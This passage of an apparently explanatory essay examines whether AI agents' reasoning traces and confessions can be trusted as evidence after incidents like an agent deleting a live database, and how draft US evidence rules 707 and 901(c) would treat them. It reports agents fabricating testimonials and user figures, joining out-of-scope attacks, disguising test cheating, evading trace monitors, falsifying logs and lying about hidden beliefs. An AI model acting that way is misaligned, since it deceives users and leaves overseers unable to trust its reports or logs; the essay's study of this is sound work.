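METR's objection matters more to investigators. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR instead gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

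A trace can leave out some of the reasons for an action and still reveal the action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects what drove the model's behaviour, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour. Evidence for one property does not establish the other. The paper also warns that if the final answer alone would have been enough for a monitor to do well on a test, the result does not show that the trace added anything.

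METR's finding applies to the attack on Hugging Face, which took days of planning. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. But the camping agent needed only one command to delete the database. It could have mistaken the live database for the test one, or disregarded a prohibition, without writing out any reasoning. METR's result therefore gives little reason to trust the trace in that case.

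Even when a reasoning trace exists, it may be too short to show whether the model recognized that its claims were false. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent emails with invented testimonials and made-up user numbers. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced such claims, its reasoning read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That gives the purpose of the numbers but includes nothing about whether they were true.

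Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested this ability in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The institute grades competition maths problems by how many minutes they take. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve half the problems at the 30.9-minute level, compared with the 3.6-minute level for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the gain is real, METR's finding now covers fewer kinds of misconduct.

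### How revealing are traces in 2026?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, contains the institute's results and OpenAI's own, more direct tests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol acts as a monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. Depending on the test, the question is whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gives the monitor the trace alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything, and compares the monitor's answers with the known facts.

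Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. This is good evidence that traces contain information that a log of tool calls lacks.

However, Astra's traces were less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. Longer traces closed much of the gap, but not in a test involving patients' opinions on health questions. In that test, a change that OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. The gap also remained in a test of destructive actions, which would include deleting a database.

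In coding tasks that Astra could pass only by cheating, it often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader of the trace could easily miss the cheating. In separate tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide its conduct, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading traces.

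OpenAI reports its results as a g-mean² score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. The score is useful for comparing models, but an investigator can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it alone, because that requires both rates. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and so does one that catches 80% and clears 90%. A report of misconduct from the first monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90:20, or 4.5:1, while a report from the second has a ratio of 80:10, or 8:1.

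A readable reasoning trace is weak evidence that a model's account of its conduct is accurate. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Leading models did well on both measures, but the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, say their method does not replace tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring. In school maths, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, particularly on harder problems.

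How a developer trains a model can also make its traces misleading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study in which researchers penalised a model for bad reasoning in its traces. The model kept cheating, but its traces looked harmless. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, another online post, argues that Anthropic has made a similar mistake. People might then see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. An investigator could make this error with "This looks like an old test copy", so the developer's training records matter here.

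The camping company may not have the original trace, because AI companies often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. If the sentence about the test copy came from a summary, the investigator also needs to know how accurate the summaries are.

Traces have some foundational validity for detecting complicated conduct, because several groups have tested monitors on cases with known answers. Error rates vary by model and task. None of these tests measures how often a short remark before a single command correctly reports what the agent had registered.

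### Explanations after the event

A language model's only memory, beyond what it learned in training, is the text its software gives it. As it reads this text, it produces patterns of internal activity, called activations, which it uses to choose its next words. If the engineer asked the question in the same session, and the software had kept every word, including the reasoning, the same model could rebuild almost the same activations it had at 14:07.

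A model asked to explain an incident often has to work out what happened from an incomplete record, as an outsider would. The software may have dropped the reasoning or shortened the history, the engineer may have pasted the log into a new chat, or the developer may have replaced the model. A statement such as "I knew I was not allowed to do that" may therefore be an inference from the log, even though it is worded as a memory.

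The confession that followed the PocketOS deletion included the claims that the model had guessed and that it had skipped verification. An investigator can test the second claim against the agent's log, since checking the database would normally have required a tool call. The first can't be tested this way because the log doesn't record guesses. The model could have produced both claims by reading back its own commands and finding no check among them. The confession may well be correct, but that wouldn't show that the model remembered anything.

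In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether nine models know more about themselves than an outsider could work out. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. They measured how the models behaved in nine sets of tests, covering misconduct such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy, and asked each model to predict its own results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match.

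Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, for other models' answers about themselves. What the models got right seems to have come mostly from general knowledge of AI systems.

They also gave each model a record of its own past behaviour and asked it to predict what it would do in other situations. An outside model with the same record predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19, so the models had no advantage in interpreting records of their own behaviour.

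These were predictions about types of situation, while the camping agent described a particular event. An investigator can still use the same control by giving the agent's transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If that model also writes "I knew I was not allowed to do that", the original confession probably adds no information beyond what is in the transcript.

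Some evidence suggests that models can do better than this. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the reply. The model then accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

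So a statement such as "I meant to do that" can depend on a model's earlier state, at least within one conversation. But in Lindsey's second test the model also falsely claimed to have intended a word it had not chosen. He describes these abilities as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The evidence concerns a single odd word, and an agent's knowledge of a rule is more complicated.

### How the question shapes the answer

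The wording of a question can change what a model reports about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. When asked directly, models almost always denied that they would give in to a user's pressure. Asking which of two situations was more likely to make them give in worked better, with a correlation of 0.22 instead of 0.04.

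Models may understate their faults when asked for a forecast, but an accusation may lead them to overstate those faults. One of the nine sets of tests measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. An engineer who asks "Why did you ignore my instruction?" assumes that the agent received the instruction and chose to disobey it. A model that tends to agree with users may accept both assumptions and base its explanation on them. Blandfort and Pawar did not test accusations about past conduct, so the size of this effect is unknown and investigators cannot simply adjust for it.

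Repeating the question does not solve this. When Blandfort and Pawar compared one half of the answers with the other, the models' predictions were consistent but still poor, or in PCAST's terms, repeatable but not accurate. If the camping agent confesses ten times, the investigator has ten outputs from one model working from one record, not ten witnesses. Varying answers would be more informative, because they would show that the question's wording or chance had influenced the confession.

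A model's later explanations can suggest what to look for in the logs. But these studies give no error rate for its account of what it knew during an earlier task, so such an account lacks foundational validity.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models' admissions more reliable by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession after its main answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the score for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting that it cheated.

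In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases where the model behaved well, so it failed to confess to a higher percentage of its actual violations. The figure also excludes false confessions, which matter more when someone has already accused the agent.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a report on the research, gives both kinds of error for five tests of hallucination, where a model makes things up:

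| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed in about 93% of the cases where it had made something up (39.2 of 42.1) and 21% of those where it had not (11.0 of 53.2). The likelihood ratio for a confession is therefore about 4.5:1, and more than one confession in five was false. These results are approximate because the two groups add up to only 95.3% of cases.

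This is close to the sort of test that forensic science lacked for decades, because it has known answers and gives rates for both types of error. But OpenAI tested its own model and calls the work a proof of concept. An investigator could not apply the 4.5:1 ratio to an agent without this training, or to any question except whether the model had made something up.

In one of OpenAI's examples of a confession, a user asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers whether or not they were right, then admitted in its confession that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words. It could discover this by recounting, without any memory of writing the letter. The evidence that it had expected to miss the target was in its trace, where it had written "We should approximate but may not be exact."

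Similarly, a trained confession might correctly report that the camping agent broke its instruction, but the logs can already establish that, provided the instruction reached the model. The confession would not show that the agent knew at 14:07 that the database was live. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because ambiguous instructions confused the model or it did not realise it had made a mistake. An agent that had mixed up two databases could therefore fail to confess until someone told it what it had done.

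One OpenAI experiment supports the method. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to cheat on its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the cheating was the easiest way to get a good score for the confession. This suggests that training can make a model's reports more honest even as its behaviour in the task gets worse, though OpenAI used relatively little data and computing power.

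### Checking reports against internal activity

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether a model detects a change inside itself. Researchers record the activations linked to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add that pattern to the model's activity. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best injection location and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false positive rate of roughly zero.

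At those rates, a model's report of an injected thought is strong evidence that there is one, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there isn't, because the model reports nothing 80% of the time when a thought has been injected and almost always when none has.

Later studies have found both higher and lower rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which a small amount of extra training raised detection of concepts not covered in that training to as much as 95.5%, with no false positives. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, almost never reported injected states of pain, sadness or fear. The one exception was a Llama model that named the state in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 for a control based on the text alone.

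*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in open models, whose internal activity outside researchers can examine, but found that detection in one of them depended strongly on the prompt. It also accepts other researchers' objection that some of its measurements show only that the injected pattern persists inside the model, not that the model recognises it.

These experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but not that a model can report whether it had registered a prohibition more than four hours earlier.

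Some researchers look for signs of lying in a model's activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. Two were probes, small programs that classify activations, and one of these was applied at the moment when the model answered the question "Did you lie?" The third detector used the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the trace and the answer.

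Methods for detecting lies by models were hard to test because it was hard to find lies to test them on. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The training may instead have changed that belief, or taught the model to repeat the phrase by reflex. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

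The researchers therefore trained 13 new versions of two Qwen models and looked for the hidden belief in other behaviour. One version, trained to treat the user as female, used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French. When a user asked whether it knew their gender, it denied having any information, although it had written in its trace that it knew and should deny knowing.

Each detector's score below is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.50.

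| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe reading the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the trace | Not compared here | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues selected cases where the trace revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

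They also rechecked an earlier probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected a calibration mistake in its code, it caught 73.2%. An investigator who relied on the first figure could have learned of the error only from a second team's report.

Their work shows why it is hard to validate a model's statement "I knew". To measure how often the statement is true, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believed, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. It is much easier to check whether a model received a prohibition than whether it took the prohibition into account before acting.

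Anthropic has also worked on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. An investigator could ask one whether the camping agent's activations at 14:07 showed awareness of the rule. But the answer would be another model's interpretation, so the investigator would need to know how often the oracle gets that question wrong. The investigator should not trust the answer more than a probe's score just because it is fluent.

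### The case for using self-reports anyway

Supporters of admitting self-reports can point to OpenAI's finding that monitors did substantially better with traces than with actions alone. An investigator who refused to consider traces would give up that added information. There is also little other evidence of motive, so without the model's words an investigator may be unable to determine it.

Self-reports can also improve with training and as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models they had told to lie, and all four generally worked better on the more capable models. In Lindsey's tests, the most capable models introspected best. A decision to dismiss self-reports based on older models could be out of date within a year.

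But newer models do not improve on every measure. Astra's traces, for example, are less revealing. A confession is also no more accurate when other evidence about motive is scarce.

Another reason for caution with a model's confessions is that the usual reason for believing a confession does not apply. People tend to believe a person who admits wrongdoing because the admission is likely to harm that person, and few would make it up. A model does not face punishment in the same way, and training may even have rewarded it for apologising to dissatisfied users. OpenAI's method works by removing the penalty for confessing.

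In the database case, the trace deserves more attention than the later statement. The model wrote the trace before the deletion, when no one had accused it of anything. The trace also contains a claim the investigator can check. If the live database had a name like "old-test-copy", and the log shows that the agent read that name at 14:06, a mistake becomes much more plausible. If the agent had just read a page of current customer orders, the trace is harder to believe.

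## Which agent records would new evidence rules for AI cover?

The AI-written summary in the database case reads, "The agent knowingly broke its instructions." If an engineer offered that opinion in a US federal court, the judge would have to test its reliability under Rule 702. No federal rule clearly requires the same test when a party shows the jury the AI's summary and calls no expert. The federal rules committee has drafted a Rule 707 to close this gap but may never adopt it. The latest draft would probably cover the summary. It would not cover the cloud provider's log, and as worded it may not cover the confession either, even though the confession needs testing more than any other record in the case.

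### How Rule 707 stalled

The committee worried that parties could easily get around Rule 702. Under that rule, an expert who relies on an AI system has to satisfy the judge that the system is reliable. But a party might instead offer the system's output with only a written certificate, or through a witness who can't explain the system. Furman gave the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

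Under the first draft, from 2025, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The Standing Committee, the parent body that approves drafts for publication, agreed in June 2025 to ask for public comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

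The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use one. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at a January hearing were also sceptical. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, wanted Rule 707 to have requirements independent of Rule 702. Capra, the committee's reporter, advised against this because the same AI output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

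In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft for further study. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and uses a definition from a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, such as when validation tests are convincing. The redraft drops the exemption for instruments, but it doesn't cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

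These changes were large enough to need a new round of public comment, but the committee decided to hear from technologists and practising lawyers first. It scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*, a digest of official notices. One member wanted lawyers for civil plaintiffs on the panels. Lawyers for Civil Justice, the corporate and defence group, proposed questions in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The group treated the need for the rules as an open question and wanted any rule to stay workable for companies as the technology changes.

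Reports since then suggest more delay. Law360 described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and mentioned the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027. The 2025 text has certainly been abandoned. The redraft is not law and has no publication date, so for now it is most useful as a careful attempt to set out what a judge should ask about AI output.

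### What a judge would ask

Under the redraft, the party offering the output must prove the same things as under Rule 702, by a preponderance of the evidence. The committee's draft note adds five questions that a judge would usually consider. The questions below use the AI-written summary as an example.

| Question for the judge | What the camping company would need to show |
|---|---|
| Were the inputs, including the training data, good enough? | That the summarising AI had all the relevant records, and why it left out the trace |
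| Has anyone validated the process in similar circumstances? | Tests on incidents where the testers knew whether the agent had registered the rule |
| What does the system record and delete, and can others reproduce or audit the output? | The prompt, the model version and the exact files that the AI read |
| Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and do they and the opponent have access? | An outside evaluation, and a way for the other side to run the same model |
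| Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works? | Roughly what a human expert would have to disclose |

The second question is the hardest to answer for this summary. A developer might have excellent results for summarising meetings or finding bugs, but those results would not show how often the system mistakes a confused agent for a disobedient one. The draft note calls this problem "function creep", meaning using a process for purposes nobody intended.

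The note also says a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. A party can overcome this if an expert explains how the machine learned its task and validation studies show a low error rate. PCAST wanted something close to this for firearms examiners. Without this exception, the rule would amount to a ban on language model output, because no engineer can currently reconstruct why a model chose the word "knowingly".

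### Which of the five records fall under the rule?

The redraft applies if AI produced the evidence, no expert witness presents it, and Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a human witness. If the company calls no expert, coverage depends on the other two conditions.

| Record | Did AI produce it? | Would it be expert testimony from a person? | Does the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's log | No | No | No |
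| Agent's own log | In part | No | Probably not |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | Usually not | Unclear |
| Later statement | Yes | Not on its face | Unclear |
| AI-written summary | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The logs are fairly easy to classify. Ordinary server software made the provider's entry at 14:07, even though an AI agent caused the event. The model wrote the delete command in the agent's own log, but the company would offer it as evidence of what the agent did. A witness who saw a person type the same command could describe it without being an expert.

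Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, made a similar distinction to the committee in May. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents, which police make with a tool called Cellebrite, may not need an expert. But if someone then runs the copy through an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, she argued, the result is an opinion and should face a reliability test. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, agreed and gave the example of software that identifies a phone owner's key contacts.

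Under that distinction, the summary is analysis. Whether the agent acted "knowingly" depends on how far one can trust a model's words about itself, and most jurors have no experience of that. The company might reply that anybody can read four short records and form a view without expertise, but then the jury could read them without the summary.

The reasoning trace is harder to classify. An employee who testified "I thought it was an old test copy" would be an ordinary witness describing their own thoughts, and Rule 702 would not apply. Read literally, the redraft therefore does not cover the trace. The argument for covering it is that we let people report their own thoughts because we assume they have some access to them, but the claim that a model has such access is a technical one that needs evidence.

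I think the better answer depends on what the company wants to prove with it.

If a party offers the trace only to show what the model wrote before the deletion, expertise is barely relevant. If the party wants the jury to conclude that the agent was mistaken, someone should have to show that such remarks match what a model has registered. A trace can also contain a technical opinion. If the agent had written "the backup failed because the disk was full", and a party offered that to prove why the backup failed, the redraft would apply fairly easily.

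The later statement shows a flaw in the redraft's wording. "I knew I was not allowed to do that" sounds like an ordinary witness's memory, so the redraft seems not to cover it. If the engineer had instead asked the same model to analyse the log and explain the deletion, and it had answered "The agent knew it was not allowed to do that", the answer would look like an expert's analysis and the redraft would probably apply. The model may have read the record and inferred an explanation both times, so a reliability test should not depend on whether the answer begins with "I" or "the agent".

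A judge could avoid this result by treating any model output about the model's own workings as a technical opinion. That reading fits the committee's purpose of stopping parties from getting around Rule 702 by leaving out the expert. It fits the draft rule's wording less well, and the draft note does not address confessions by AI agents.

### What is left for Rule 901(b)(9)

Records outside Rule 707 would still have to pass Rule 901(b)(9), the authentication rule for machine output. According to the redraft's note, AI output that passes Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but passing Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to admit output that Rule 707 covers.

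Rule 901(b)(9) would therefore hardly matter for the AI-written summary, but it would remain the only test of accuracy for the two logs, at the lenient standard. That standard seems acceptable for the provider's log, since another company keeps it and engineers know how servers fail. It is less acceptable for a log that the agent could have influenced, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in July 2026.

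If the committee raised the standard for every machine record, parties would have to prove the accuracy of phone bills and email timestamps that nobody seriously doubts. The Justice Department is already concerned that Rule 707 would cover routine technologies that contain some AI.

### An output that nobody can cross-examine

The draft note acknowledges that once a judge admits AI output, "it may be more difficult to attack the weight" of it, because a party may then present it to the jury with no human expert to question. This bears directly on the choice between an admissibility threshold and weight. The opponent can present studies, call its own expert, or show that the system has produced contradictory output. The committee still regards the lack of cross-examination as a concern and suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes.

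Without cross-examination, a judge has less reason to pass a doubt about reliability to the jury.

An opponent with access to the summarising AI could partly address this by running it a hundred times, changing the order of the records, or removing the confession, and checking whether "knowingly" disappears from the summary. If it did, the jury would learn that the summary rested on the confession and added nothing to it. A human expert who has read the confession can't redo the analysis as if they hadn't. But the opponent needs the same model version and the original prompt to run these tests, which is why the note's questions about access and reproducibility matter. Without the tests, the jury would have only a general warning about machines to help it judge the summary's confident wording.

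### Treating the machine as a witness

Roth had proposed a broader approach in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*. She argued that some machine evidence, like a person's testimony, depends on the credibility of its source. A machine's output may be false by design, unclear or based on poor analysis of its data. She wanted safeguards against these problems, including access before trial, ways to impeach a machine's output, jury instructions and, in some cases, a requirement of corroboration.

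Requiring corroboration is an attractive safeguard for the confession. A court could refuse to rely on "I knew" unless the log showed that the instruction had reached the model. But delivery doesn't prove that the agent took the instruction into account, so a corroborated confession could still be wrong about that. The companies that own the models have commercial reasons to resist access rules. Roth doesn't think her safeguards remove the need for a threshold. In May she told the committee that admitting AI analysis with no Rule 702 scrutiny was untenable.

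Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), argues that existing rules can handle forgeries and experts who use AI. He sees a gap for ordinary witnesses, because no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

The hearsay rule does not currently cover AI output, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. The committee also doubted that the rule suits machines, because it is meant to make parties bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it seems, because courts exclude human hearsay for the same reason, that the speaker isn't there to answer questions. The remedy would differ, since a party can call an absent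 person as a witness but would need an expert to show that an AI system is reliable.

If the hearsay rules applied to the agent as they do to people, the summary and the confession in the database records would be hearsay when the company offered them to prove that the agent knowingly broke its instructions. The trace might be admitted, because Rule 803(3) allows a statement of what the speaker was thinking at the time, but generally not a later statement of memory. This distinction matches the reasons for preferring the trace.

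The match is partly luck, though, because the exception for present thoughts rests on the belief that people have less chance to invent a story on the spot. Nobody has shown that the same holds for models, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote false entries during the run. Hearsay law would also need a new way to handle the exemption that generally lets a party use statements by its opponent's employees and agents against that opponent. If a customer sued the camping company over lost data, the customer might argue that the AI was the company's legal agent. If the court agreed, the confession would be admissible after all, with no test of reliability.

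### The case for changing nothing

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents it on the committee, argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. The department believes that parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that a rule would be premature. The witness who wanted an independent Rule 707 searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no example involving generative AI.

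Owens disagreed and told the committee that federal defenders are already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the time was right. Both accounts could be accurate, because a search of case law finds only disputes that a judge wrote about, and many criminal cases end in a guilty plea before any judge rules on the evidence. Neither side has produced a count. Each also has an interest, since prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence and defenders have to answer it.

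Rule 611 is a weak substitute because it permits a judge to ask for an expert but doesn't require one, and it sets no standard for what the expert must prove. The history of Rule 702 suggests that many judges would leave the question to the jury. The department's complaint about definitions is stronger. Courts would have to use a 2020 definition written for policy purposes to separate AI from ordinary software in thousands of cases, and parties would fight over the boundary.

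States have not reached a consensus either, according to Bellin's abstract. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence put the federal proposal on its agenda for December 2025 (*Agenda*, 2025).

### When someone says the record is fake

Rule 707 is written for evidence that everyone knows an AI produced. The committee has separately drafted Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side says is fabricated. That draft is aimed mainly at deepfakes, but it also covers text and other digital content, so it could apply to a log or a chat message.

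Under the draft, the party that objects to an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. An accusation alone does not meet this standard. If the objector succeeds, the party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose the firm that sold the agent claims somebody used a chatbot to invent the confession. If the firm argues only that anyone could easily do this, the ordinary lenient standard still applies. If it produces the chat service's records and they contain no such message at 18:32, the burden moves to the camping company. If the judge then thinks the message is probably fake but a sensible juror could find it genuine, the jury sees it under the present rule but not under Rule 901(c).

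It is less clear how the draft would apply if the agent itself had falsified an entry in its log. The file would be authentic in the sense that it is the agent's real log. But if the company offered it as a record of the commands the agent ran, generative AI would have fabricated part of that record. The draft could be read to cover this, although the committee was thinking of people who fake videos. To trigger the inquiry, the objector needs evidence about the particular item. A mismatch with the provider's log might be enough, but the 7% figure from the OpenAI transcripts would not justify an inquiry into some other agent's log.

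Shapiro asked how anyone could make the first showing if fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that there can be other signs, such as the device an item came from. Furman worried instead that a defendant could make the showing just by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Several members doubted that any rule was needed, since courts have long dealt with forgeries and offering a fake is a crime.

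A survey of federal trial judges gave them some support. About 45% of the judges asked responded, and only 15 of those 931 had met a deepfake challenge. Yet a narrow majority of the judges with no such experience wanted the rules amended. The count of 15 also can't include fakes that nobody noticed. In October, OpenAI and Meta warned of the difficulties deepfakes could cause in court, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported OpenAI's doubt that courts will have a dependable way to detect them.

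The committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve in case the problem grows. That is risky because rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

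## What do investigators who work without a jury do?

Most AI incidents never reach a court, so no judge will apply Rule 702 or a future Rule 707 to the evidence. Other investigators and judges have long worked without a jury. They rarely refuse to look at a record, but several check it, or look for other evidence that supports it, before they base a finding on it.

| Body | Does it keep doubtful records out at the start? | What must happen before a finding relies on one? |
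|---|---|---|
| US accident board | No | Staff validate the recorder data that the final report uses |
| US federal agencies | Only irrelevant or repetitive ones | The evidence must be reliable and substantial |
| California state agencies | Only if responsible people would not rely on such evidence | Hearsay needs other support if the opponent objects in time |
| International Criminal Court | Judges may, but often don't | Judges assess the evidence when they reach a verdict |

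### From the wreckage to the final report

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of US plane crashes and of some road, rail and ship accidents. It holds no trials, and no rules of admissibility limit what its investigators may read. But the NTSB's *Flight Data Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations*, a non-binding staff guide from 2002, describes a staff routine for flight data recorders, which log an aircraft's speed, height and other measurements and are built to survive crashes.

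In an NTSB investigation, nobody may open the recorder or download its data at the crash site. An airline or manufacturer that downloads the data without permission can lose its place in the investigation. Staff send the recorder to a laboratory in Washington, where a specialist copies the data and checks that the recorder captured something. The NTSB normally keeps the original data until the investigation ends.

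The specialist then has to translate the data, which the recorder stores as strings of ones and zeros. The airline or manufacturer supplies the position of each measurement and the formula that converts it to feet or knots. The wrong formula would give the wrong altitude even if the recording were intact. Staff can also line the data up with radar and the cockpit voice recording.

Investigators may use preliminary data while they are still working, but copies that leave the laboratory must carry a note that some of the data may not be validated. The final report must use validated data. This is effectively a threshold test, though a limited one, because staff validate only the measurements and time periods that matter to the investigation. The camping company's investigator could likewise concentrate on the log entries around 14:07.

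People with different interests help check recorder data. When the NTSB sets up a group to study a recorder, its members typically come from the aviation regulator, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. They can comment on the draft factual report, which normally covers how staff extracted the data and how good the data are.

Aviation engineers do much of the testing of flight recorders before any crash, often years before. The FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Digital Flight Data Recorder Systems* (2010) gives guidance on certifying and maintaining recorder systems. US rules also require a recorder to take its airspeed, altitude and direction readings from sources that meet accuracy requirements. Some problems still go undetected, and AIN's *NTSB concerned about FDR samplings* (2007) reported that the NTSB had recommended changes to recorder systems after investigating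 the quality of their data. Nobody had certified the software that wrote the camping agent's log, so the investigator would have to test that software after the incident.

### Facts for the court, conclusions for safety

The NTSB's specialists write factual reports, and its board members later vote on the probable cause. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars any part of the NTSB's accident report from use in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the board's report, which contains its conclusions, but let litigants use the investigators' factual reports. A family suing an airline can therefore show a jury the altitude data, but not the NTSB's view that the pilot caused the crash.

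The ban leaves the court to decide who is to blame. It also gives manufacturers and airlines less reason to withhold information, since the NTSB's conclusions can't be quoted against them at trial. But the jury never hears the conclusions of the people who studied the accident most closely. An AI company that opens its transcripts to outsiders has the same worry about lawsuits as manufacturers and airlines.

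### A self-driving car in Tempe

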